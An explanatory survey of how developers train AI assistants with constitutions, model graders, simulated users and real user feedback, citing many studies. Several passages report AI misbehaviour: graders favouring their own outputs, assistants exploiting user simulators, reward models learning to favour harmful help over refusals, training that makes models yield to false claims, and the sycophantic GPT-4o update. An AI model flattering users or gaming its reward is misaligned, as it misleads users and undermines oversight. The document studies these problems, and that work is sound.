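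Models also differ when principles conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on over 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values. In one, an employee wanted a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would halve costs. The models' answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

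In the same study, three models checked whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Each pair agreed about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 48% expected by chance. This is similar to the 72.6% agreement between InstructGPT's contractors, although the tasks were different. Replacing raters with a document therefore doesn't remove disagreement over what counts as a good answer. It can also give a single feedback model's leanings more influence, because they can affect every label, while the personal leanings of 40 contractors partly cancel out.

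### Making interpretation more consistent

A developer can reduce disagreement among models by telling them how to read a rule, as courts do with principles of legal interpretation. He et al. tried 12 such instructions, including to read a rule narrowly or in light of its purpose, on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For all five, the models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they were given no instruction. The best instruction varied from rule to rule. Rewriting ambiguous rules also made judgments more consistent.

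In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) got more limited results from rewriting. They had models infer principles from people's choices in datasets including PRISM, then used the principles to predict further choices. When two models applied the same principle to the same pair of answers, they picked the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model repeating the task picked the same answer about 81% of the time, which means much of the disagreement between models came from inconsistency within each model.

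When the principles were better written, the method of combining them into a decision mattered less. Agreement between a model that weighed all the principles together and a simple majority vote over them rose from 73% to 78%. But rewriting hardly changed how often different models agreed about an individual principle. Clifford and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating a constitution together with the model that applies it. A developer who changes the feedback model should repeat the tests, even if the constitution stays the same.

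Consistency is only useful if the shared reading is right. If five models follow an instruction to read "offensive" narrowly, they may agree that an answer is harmless when the people it describes would find it insulting. Models can also share a default without being instructed. Most models lean secular in English, so a panel of them might unanimously approve a condolence that a religious user would find cold.

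Before buying a large set of ratings, a developer can have several models apply each principle to a few hundred borderline requests. If the models disagree about a question with a right answer, such as a safe dose, an expert can clarify the rule. For words such as "respectful" or "offensive", the developer should also show people from the groups concerned some of the answers on which all the models agreed. Their objections can reveal where they understand a word differently from the models, and the developer can add their understanding to the constitution as an explanation or an example.

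## Generating preferences and users with a model

A constitution can describe what a model should look for in an answer, but it can't supply the tastes of particular people or the user's side of a conversation. Developers who lack raters or users often use a model instead. The model may grade answers, sometimes while playing a person of a given age or background, or it may simulate a user in conversation. Each use needs its own test, since a model that is good at choosing between two answers may still write nothing like a real user.

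### How a model grades answers

UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023, is an early and widely used example of synthetic preference data. GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and developers then paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones.

Graders now score whole conversations too. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used this procedure:

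1. The grader receives the conversation and a short summary of what the user wanted, which the assistant never sees.
2. Its instructions name three criteria: whether the assistant addressed the request, whether its help was useful, and whether it was clear. They also describe the levels of the scale. A 4 or 5, for instance, means that the answer partly helps but has notable errors or gaps.
3. The grader writes a brief explanation, followed by a whole number from 0 to 10.
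4. A second model does the same, and a program averages the two scores.

The average served directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. One training run used about 100,000 conversations. People in the same project needed a median of 128 seconds to choose between two answers, so 100,000 choices would have taken them about 3,600 hours.

This procedure applies the same three criteria to every user. A secular condolence could score 9 for clarity and usefulness even if the bereaved person wanted a prayer. Unless the developer adds something to the instructions, such as a constitution or a description of the user, the scores place responses on one scale of quality for all users, as the Bradley-Terry formula does.

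Graders also have biases, such as scoring long answers and their own writing too highly. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a study of debates between models, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6-sol gave its own arguments 2.75 out of 3 for how well they justified their positions, while other models gave them 1.95. Suh and colleagues guarded against such biases by using three different models to test the assistants they had trained.

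Model graders can work well for comparing whole assistants. Suh and colleagues tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations, where graders check each answer against about 11 requirements. WildBench scores closely follow the ratings human voters give models on Chatbot Arena (r² = 0.94). But these are averages over many conversations, and they don't show that a grader picks the answer a particular user would.

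### Adding personas

Developers can make synthetic judgments more varied with persona prompting, which means telling the grader to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a 70-year-old farmer or a student who dislikes long explanations. They hope a thousand personas will disagree in roughly the way a thousand people would.

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether assistants can learn a user's preferences from past conversations, used a model to generate both the users and their preferences. The model wrote 252 detailed personas and gave each one eight preferences tied to people, places or objects in their lives. For example, one researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods when writing with another. The model then played the persona in conversation. It scored each answer from 1 to 10 against the relevant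 preference, hinted at what was wrong, and continued until an answer scored 10.

Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences, and the researchers revised about 9% of the cases. The data is useful for testing because the developer knows exactly what each persona wants. But a model invented those preferences, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not fully represent the behaviour and diversity of real users.

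Nor does an invented point of view come with a number of people who hold it. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), which describes a method for estimating public opinion with a model, deals with this by weighting all the perspectives within a group equally:

group's estimated opinion = (1/m) × sum of the opinions predicted for its m perspectives

Suppose a model writes three perspectives for rural parents on closing small schools and predicts support of 10%, 50% and 90%, which average to 50%. If eight in ten rural parents actually held the first view and one in ten held each of the others, the true figure would be 22%. The developer can use census data to weight groups by their share of the population, but only a survey of real parents could show how to weight the perspectives within this group.

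### Whether personas answer like the people they describe

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) gives reasons to expect distortion when a model stands in for people. Text on the web rarely identifies its author's race, gender or disability, and when such an identity is mentioned, the writer is often an outsider describing the group. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's most typical answer over its range of answers.

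They tested this with 3,200 participants, 16 identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it might see the issue differently because it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. When the question was what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to what people with impaired vision had written in 18 of 24 comparisons. The same was true in 16 of 24 comparisons for non-binary people and 23 of 24 for white people.

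This distortion didn't appear when the model judged whether a message was toxic, but the personas also made little difference to its answers. A developer who adds personas to a grader could therefore get much the same judgment from each one. Giving the model a name associated with a group, instead of stating the group, brought its answers somewhat closer to those of real members, though this can't work for identities that names don't reveal.

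Somewhat newer models had similar faults. Venkit, Li and colleagues audited personas from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 in *A Tale of Two Identities*. According to Penn State, the researchers compared the self-descriptions of more than 1,500 personas with those of real people, and found that the models overemphasised race and used more stereotyped language.

The best recent evidence comes from Jang and colleagues, who compared personas' answers with national surveys in South Korea. They put eight policy questions about the environment and the low birth rate to 640 detailed personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. Across demographic groups, the share of GPT-6-sol personas choosing a given position differed from the survey by 29 percentage points on average. On one question about work and family, every persona chose the same position, compared with 61% of Koreans.

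The personas also varied less within demographic groups than real people do. On one survey's original questions, two personas of the same sex, age, education level and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

The differences between groups were no more accurate. In 110 comparisons where the survey had found one group more favourable than another, the personas matched that order in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in ten. For example, personas aged 60 and over were the least likely to favour stricter penalties for environmental harm, at 32%, but real Koreans of that age were slightly more favourable than those in their twenties. A developer who used these personas to represent older users would have moved the assistant away from those users' views.

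With no persona, the average gap from the national results was 41 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, but adding a full life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. Jang and colleagues tested six models, including versions of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen released in 2026, and all had similar problems.

Personas may still be useful for finding arguments. In simulated debates, the models produced nearly twice as many distinct reasons, and most produced reasons for both sides. A developer could use such debates to draft contrasting answers, then ask people which they prefer.

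### Imitating one rater

A developer who has a few of a person's judgments can give the grader those instead of a demographic description. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends this because people in the same group can differ, and because using recorded choices doesn't create differences between groups where none exist.

The improvement so far is small. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tested how well models predict a person's ratings from one to eight examples of that person's earlier ratings. With eight examples, the models correctly predicted 50.1% of harmlessness ratings and 52.5% of helpfulness ratings. With eight examples from somebody else, the figures were 46.0% and 48.3%. The advantage therefore comes from the person's own judgments, and it grew with the number of examples.

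But for harmlessness, always guessing the person's most common label did about as well as the models. On items where at least two of three raters had agreed, it was right 50.2% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the models. For helpfulness the models did better, at 52.7% against 46.4%. The majority label of the three raters matched an individual rater's label more than three quarters of the time, though this figure is inflated because that rater was one of the three. For an ordinary answer, asking two other people probably still reveals more about a rater than asking a model to imitate that rater.

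### When synthetic preferences agree only with each other

A model trained on some synthetic preferences predicts the rest well, which can make them seem reliable. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this success extends to real users. They collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. For a smaller set of questions, they picked real answers at four levels of popularity and asked models to write answers aimed at the same levels.

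Another model scored every answer for its logic, its emotional appeal and its expression, meaning how striking or memorable the wording was. The researchers then trained predictors to use these scores to rank answers by popularity. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) and how often the predictor picked the most popular of four answers.

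| Predictor trained on | Tested on | Rank correlation | Picked the top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic answers | Synthetic answers | 0.947 | 90% |
| Real answers | Synthetic answers | 0.759 | 80% |
| Synthetic answers | Real answers | −0.073 | 25% |

Random guessing would pick the top answer 25% of the time, so the predictor trained on synthetic answers was useless for real ones. Synthetic answers written to be popular contained more claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. Real popular answers had more emotional appeal, more striking expression and slightly less explicit reasoning. The predictor trained on synthetic answers relied more on logic, which probably explains why it failed. The synthetic answers written to be popular may also have been somewhat more emotional and striking, which would explain why the predictor trained on real answers could rank them.

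Votes on real answers are hard to predict by any method. The best predictor Zhang and colleagues built reached a correlation of only 0.359, so the fair comparison for −0.073 is 0.359, not 0.947. Models asked directly to judge the real answers also did poorly, with correlations from −0.127 for ChatGPT to 0.182 for Claude.

A popular answer isn't necessarily a good one. Votes depend on when an answer appeared and who saw it, and a joke can get more votes than an accurate explanation of why antibiotics don't cure colds. A developer who trained an assistant to win votes might make it funnier and less reliable. In a separate test, 100 people compared ordinary AI answers with real ones from the sites. They judged the AI answer more human-looking in only 6.7% of comparisons, but chose it as the one they would rather like or endorse in 60.4%. So the failure to predict votes doesn't mean people dislike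 the answers models write.

A reward model that predicts 95% of a grader's choices has learned the grader's preferences, but a developer needs choices made by people to test whether it has learned what people prefer. A few hundred human comparisons would reveal a failure as large as this one, provided they were kept out of training and drawn from the requests the assistant will receive.

### Training against simulated users

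In a conversation, an assistant's first answer affects what the user says next. Grading finished answers doesn't teach the assistant to handle a whole conversation, so it needs to practice with someone who replies. A developer without users can have a model play them, usually by telling the model what the user wants and asking it to write the user's messages.

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and varied only the simulator. Every simulator was built from the same 14-billion-parameter model and received a summary of a real user's goal, taken from the public WildChat collection. Conversations lasted up to five rounds, and the graders described earlier then scored them. The main comparison covered four simulators:

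- Plain role-play, in which the model wrote every user message. Its instructions told it to be brief, to start with vague requests and to make occasional mistakes.
- Role-play with real openings, in which the first message came from a real WildChat user and the model wrote the rest.
- Role-play with real openings and personas, such as an impatient user, one who makes many typing errors, or one who asks about things the assistant can't know.
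- A fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from about 269,000 real English conversations to write the user's next message or end the conversation. It too began with real openings.

One of those real conversations shows what role-play tends to miss. A user who wanted to turn a website into a PDF said so in half a sentence. The assistant explained how, and the user asked, "Can you do that for me?" When the assistant apologised that it could not, the user left without saying thank you or goodbye.

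The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. Participants chose the answer they preferred at each turn, for at least five turns. The assistant trained with plain role-play won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting assistant (margin of error about four points) and 57.3% with the role-play assistant. Participants often described the simulator-trained assistant's writing as more personal and natural, though some found it too long.

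The human study left out the two intermediate simulators, but the WildBench evaluation included every simulator. It also included an assistant trained without a simulator, by writing the next reply in real WildChat conversations.

| Training partner | Wins against the starting assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Plain role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
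| Role-play, real openings | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Real conversations, no simulator | 67.9% | 61.0% |

The best assistant is 10.4 points ahead of the starting one. Real openings account for 3.0 of those points and personas for only 1.1. In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with personas beat the one trained without them 51.0% of the time, which could be chance.

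The benefit of the fine-tuned simulator depended heavily on the type of task. In creative writing, the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements than the assistant trained with the role-play simulator. The gap was 11.8 points in role-playing and 10.2 in editing, but there was no significant difference in mathematics and programming. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those two subjects depends mostly on solving the problem, while open-ended work depends on following what the user wants as the conversation goes on. The study with people used only open-ended tasks, where a better simulator should help most.

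The assistant also improved on requirements that the researchers labelled neutrality and cultural sensitivity. The researchers' examples of these are staying polite with a confused user and giving a balanced account of a company's culture, so the improvement is little evidence that the assistant would handle questions about abortion or religion better.

A larger simulator helped only if it had learned from real users. Assistants trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator won 68.4% of comparisons with their starting version, and those trained with a 32-billion-parameter version won 75.0%. Newer and larger models that role-played users with personas brought no significant gain. Real users often write less fluently than more capable models do.

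### How simulated users differ from real ones

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, role-play produced an assistant no better than the original. Studies of the simulators themselves help explain why. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. The agent solved 63.6% of the problems with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, an effect Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode".

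The simulators made the agent's work easier. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Simulators tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a customer might only say they want to return something. When the conversation went badly, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often politely tried another approach. An assistant trained with these simulators gets little practice with users who insist on a false claim, so a developer who wants that practice has to write that behavior into the scenario.

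Simulators also rated the agent more highly than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task. A developer who used the same model as both user and judge would give the agent an easier conversation and then a higher overall rating.

In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found another difference between people and simulated users. In tasks such as planning a trip or learning a skill, the 146 participants usually worked things out step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start. Choosing gifts was the exception. An assistant trained on requests for complete plans may learn to give long plans to people who only wanted to choose a destination first.

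These comparisons describe average behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) measured whether simulators reproduce the whole range of user behaviour. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals. A model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to answers. A program then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

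The main measure of difference between two sets of users is zero if every cluster is equally common in both. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest simulator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, it was UserLM-8b, a small model fine-tuned to imitate users, which differed by 0.411. UserLM-8b had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test. On coding, Gemini imitated some behaviours well, such as rejecting a solution and asking for another. It failed to capture users who were terse or gave orders, and it added enthusiasm, thanks and farewells that real users rarely offered.

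Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating users. In a preliminary test on writing, a small pretrained Qwen model resembled real users more closely than its assistant-trained version did. Prompting a simulator to be more realistic doesn't reliably help. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

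### How much real data a simulator needs

Nobody has established the minimum number of conversations needed. Suh and colleagues used about 269,000 and didn't try fewer, so their results don't show whether 5,000 would be enough. The least demanding step they tested was to start simulated conversations with real opening messages. A developer can collect those without keeping any replies, for instance from a waiting list or a search box.

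The data also has to come from similar use, because training on open-ended chats evidently doesn't prepare a simulator to play a customer with a specific task, such as changing an airline booking. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, UserLM-8b scored 62.0 for overall similarity to people, while DeepSeek-V3.1, a general model playing a role, scored 76.0. Three other specialised simulators also failed to beat the best general ones. Zhou and colleagues think these small specialised models struggled to follow the detailed instructions for each task.

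A developer with a large collection of real conversations may not need a simulator. On WildBench, the assistant trained directly on WildChat did about as well as the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. That test favours direct training, because the assistant writes only one reply to an existing conversation. In longer simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Suh and colleagues didn't include the directly trained assistant in their study with people, so it's unclear how much of the 58.1% came from simulation and how much from the real data behind it.

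### Detecting a poor simulator

An assistant can overfit to the user simulator it trains with and score well only with that simulator. To check for this, Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulators not used in its training, including one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations with different models. The table shows each assistant's gain over the starting assistant, in points out of 100.

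| Tested with | Trained with plain role-play | Trained with openings and personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-play | 20.0 | 19.1 | 20.2 |
| Role-play, real openings and personas | 16.7 | 20.7 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12.0 | 19.4 | 21.6 |
| Simulator fine-tuned on later conversations | 11.9 | 15.7 | 21.7 |

The three training methods look equally good when the assistants are tested with plain role-play. When they are tested with the fine-tuned simulators, which behave more like people, the assistant trained with plain role-play loses 40% of its gain. The gap between assistants also widens as conversations with the fine-tuned simulator grow longer, so a test of one or two exchanges could miss it.

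Even the strictest of these tests was too optimistic. The role-play assistant still gained about 12 points with the unfamiliar simulators, while people saw no improvement in its writing. A large drop between simulators is therefore a good reason to reject a training partner, but a small drop is weaker evidence that the partner is sound.

The simulators in such a test should differ. Mehri and colleagues found that many behave alike, especially those from the same model family, so five simulators might agree because they are all too polite. Mixing different simulators can also make the simulated population more realistic. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation reduced the gap on coding from 0.246 to 0.226, but adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to Gemma 4 31B, a similar simulator, increased the gap.

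Before training anything, a developer can check a simulator by giving it the first part of a real conversation and comparing its next message with what the user wrote. Suh and colleagues tried nine such comparisons. Scores for similarity in meaning, message length and the decision to end the conversation roughly tracked the quality of the resulting assistants, while scores for word length and capitalisation did not. Role-playing models almost never ended a conversation, which is easy to spot without statistics.

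Some conversations with people are still necessary. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area to see whether the ranking of assistants stays the same. The conversations used for this check should be separate from those used to improve the simulator.

Developers also need to repeat the check during training. As the assistant changes, it leads the simulator into conversations unlike those in the simulator's training data. The simulator's replies then become less realistic, and the assistant can learn to exploit them. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from the middle of real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or retraining the simulator on new conversations with the updated assistant. Short simulations give the assistant less chance to learn that a question asked early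 can help later, and retraining requires conversations with real users, which the developer was trying to do without.

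## Learning from the feedback of real users

Once an assistant is in use, its developer can learn from people who asked for something themselves and know whether they got it. Their reactions are free and come from the deployment population, or at least the part of it that reacts. If good behaviour depends on hearing from many kinds of users, training on these reactions should teach an assistant things that a small pool of raters can't. Experiments give some support for this on general answer quality, but training on users' reactions can make an assistant worse on honesty and refusals.

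### What users leave behind

Many chat services let users mark an answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or an emoji, but few do. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users gave a "Love" reaction, a heart, to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot. These reactions were concentrated in conversations where users asked for recommendations, worked on personal writing or bonded with the chatbot, and often came at the end of the conversation.

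With millions of users, even a 0.1% reaction rate yields plenty of data, but the people who react may not resemble those who don't. Suppose 40% of users are young and everyone sends the same number of messages. If young users react to three answers in 1,000 and older users to one in 2,000, young users supply 80% of the reactions. The people who use a feedback button can therefore be as unrepresentative as a badly recruited group of raters.

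Follow-up messages are more common and more informative. A user who writes "I asked for Python, not C++" has explained what was wrong with the answer. But such messages need interpreting, and developers usually use a model to do it. *WildFeedback* (2024) compared a GPT model's labels with people's. People agreed with 83% of the model's labels of dissatisfaction, but the model caught only 48% of the messages that people had labelled this way. People also found the task hard. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.54 with each other and 0.50 with the model.

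Companies keep most of their logs private, so researchers depend heavily on *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, to anyone who agreed twice to have their conversations published. Users didn't need an account. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about a million conversations from 204,736 internet addresses. The United States, Russia and China supplied nearly half of them, and 53% of the exchanges were in English. A later version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

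These users are varied but not typical. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody knows their ages or backgrounds, and that free, anonymous access may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people looking for explicit content. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 Microsoft Bing Copilot users, and found that WildChat most resembled the conversations of Copilot's most active users. Simple factual questions made up 62% of Copilot tasks at the start of the study period, compared with 32% in WildChat. The later WildChat data also contains many near-identical prompts that probably came from automated programs.

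WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled IP address, but one person can have several addresses and several people can share one. The newer *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) avoids this problem by using complete ChatGPT histories donated by active users recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who also described their own backgrounds. A developer can use this data to compare users by background, while WildChat allows comparisons only by place, language and habits of use.

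### Turning replies into a reward model

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, trained a reward model on users' follow-up messages, without paid raters. They first had a model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat. About 82% didn't judge the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive, since satisfied users mostly move on to their next request.

The researchers then built their training data as follows:

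1. They kept English and Chinese conversations and removed those that needed images, web searches or other tools, along with very short or very long ones.
2. The model sorted each follow-up into one of five levels: explicit rejection ("This is wrong"), correction of an error ("You calculated the last step wrong"), no clear verdict, positive engagement ("Great point! What about the dynamic case?") and explicit satisfaction ("Perfect answer").
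3. A program looked for unclear follow-ups within two turns of a positive one on a similar subject, and relabelled them as positive. This added about 12,310 positive examples.
4. The model checked complaints about refusals. Where a user had complained about a proper refusal of a harmful request, the researchers corrected the label. There were about 572 such cases.
5. They dropped the remaining unclear cases, which left about 186,000 examples with four levels.

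When a user's message was unclear, the instructions for step 2 allowed the labelling model to make its own judgement of the answer and mark it as positive or negative. The data therefore mixes users' verdicts with the model's own, and Peng and colleagues don't report the proportions.

A follow-up concerns one answer, so there is no pair to compare with the Bradley-Terry formula. Peng and colleagues used an ordinal objective, which relies only on the order of the levels. If y is the level, from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction, the reward model estimates three probabilities: that y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The answer's score is

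R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Suppose the user had corrected an error, which is level 2. The right responses to the three questions are then yes, no and no, so the loss is −log(0.9) − log(0.4) − log(0.9), or about 1.13. Most of the loss comes from the second question, which the model got wrong, so training lowers the score of similar answers. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this score has a fixed meaning, so a developer can use it to compare answers to different requests.

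The larger of the two resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as reward models trained on conventional preference data. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, it scored 78.4% at normal difficulty, while eight conventional models scored between 71.5% and 80.0%. On the hard version, where the worse answer is presented more attractively, it scored 69.7%, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. Part of this lead may come from its being built on a newer language model than most of the conventional models were.

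On a test of human preferences, however, it scored 62.5%, in the middle of the range. Learning from real users had not made it better than conventional models at predicting what people like.

### Whether more users make a better reward model

Peng and colleagues also ran the experiment most relevant to whether an assistant needs many users. They built pairs of equal-sized datasets, one with ten times as many users as the other, and trained a reward model on each dataset. At every size, the model trained on data from more users scored higher on RM-Bench.

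This is good evidence that variety helps, but it doesn't show what kind. A dataset with ten times as many users but the same number of examples has a tenth as many from each user, so it probably covers more subjects and ways of asking. In the datasets with fewer users, more of the examples must also come from heavy users, and in WildChat some of these may be automated programs. A developer might get the same benefit by choosing more varied requests, whoever wrote them.

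RM-Bench also can't show whether the reward model became fairer to different users. It tests chat, mathematics, programming and safety, and each item has one answer that counts as better for everybody. A reward model could improve in all four areas and still prefer a secular condolence for a religious user.

In another test, Peng and colleagues checked whether reward models could predict users' satisfaction with individual answers, and theirs did best. Before this test, they removed complaints that seemed to reflect personal taste rather than a bad answer. That is sensible for measuring general quality, but it removes the disagreements that matter for value pluralism.

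Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made a similar comparison with a test that does account for personal taste. They trained one assistant on conversations from 1,268 WildChat users and another on a similar amount of data from just ten. A model judged the assistants' answers based on each test user's past conversations. The assistant trained on more users won more often, and its advantage grew with more data. So ten people are too few to learn from, but the experiment doesn't show whether 100 well-chosen people would be enough.

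### Complaints about proper refusals

The 572 corrected complaints made up about 0.3% of Peng and colleagues' data but had a large effect on refusals. The researchers retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter reward model, leaving out the correction, the added positive examples, or both. The table shows how often each version scored the right answer higher in RM-Bench's safety cases.

| Training data | Cases that call for a refusal | Harmless cases |
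|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without added positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without corrected complaints | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the correction, the reward model learned that users dislike refusals and scored almost any answer above a refusal. An assistant trained on those scores would learn to help with harmful requests. Users who want dangerous information have an incentive to complain when they are refused, and collecting feedback from more of them would not remove that bias.

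The correction also made the reward model wrongly prefer a refusal in 28% of harmless cases, up from 3%. So the users' uncorrected complaints contained useful information about over-refusal, and a few hundred labels were enough to shift the model from one error towards the other.

### Learning from what the user asked for next

A reward model reduces a complaint to a number, but the complaint often explains how to improve the answer. Jin and colleagues used these explanations. They defined feedback more broadly than Peng and colleagues, including any message in which a user refined or clarified the request. By this definition, 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat contained feedback, as did 83% of those sent after the fifth turn of a conversation.

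In the first method, a model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer based on the user's follow-up. If the user asked for statistics, for example, the rewrite includes some. The developer then uses DPO to train on preference pairs in which the rewrite is preferred to the original.

The model also summarises each user's past conversations in a persona, such as someone who likes numbers and concrete evidence. The assistant receives this persona during training, so it can learn that an answer suits one kind of person without generalising it to everyone. These personas are based on what real people asked for, unlike the invented ones that developers use for synthetic preferences.

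The second method covers requests with no follow-up. The assistant writes 64 answers to each, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst to form a pair.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with both methods and had OpenAI's o3 model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama won 32.5% of comparisons before this training and 52.0% after training on rewrites, or 54.9% when it also used the persona while answering. Training on rewrites made without seeing the user's follow-up raised the win rate to only 46.3%, so the feedback itself was useful.

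In a small study, ten people preferred the assistants trained by the two methods to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. They judged on behalf of strangers whose conversations they had read, so the study doesn't show that the WildChat users would have preferred them too.

Nearly all the improvement depended on filtering. The win rate rose by 23.4 points when Jin and colleagues kept only the rewrites that a reward model rated highly, but by only 2.5 points when they used every rewrite. The reward model was a conventional one, so learning from users still relied on the older kind of preference data.

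Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, did without both rewrites and a reward model. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), compares how likely the model finds each token of its answer before and after it has read the user's reply:

A = log P(token, given the conversation and the reply) − log P(token, given the conversation alone)

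Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user objects that they wanted only yes or no. If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 0.5 to 0.05 once the model has seen this objection, A is about −2.3, and the model learns to stop sooner. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

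The researchers trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for containing feedback. The improvements were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it followed checkable instructions 85.0% of the time, up from 83.9%. With 14,000 randomly chosen conversations, these figures were 50.7% and 84.5%, and the model did slightly worse on hard mathematics and programming.

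SDPO adapted much faster to individuals. When a simulated user wanted short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. The model also switched styles when the user's preference flipped. Kleine Buening and colleagues didn't test this with real people, who are less consistent than a simulator with a fixed preference.

The method can make a model less honest. Suppose a user replies that antibiotics have always cured their colds. A model that tends to give in to such replies is more likely to agree after seeing this one, and training then teaches it to agree before anyone has objected. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that training on follow-ups can reward misleading answers or violations of safety rules, and that the method can't separate honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest adding principles to the prompt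 that the model uses to interpret the reply. Their main benchmarks, which covered helpfulness, instructions, knowledge, mathematics, programming and creative writing, would not reveal this problem.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure of user feedback happened at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

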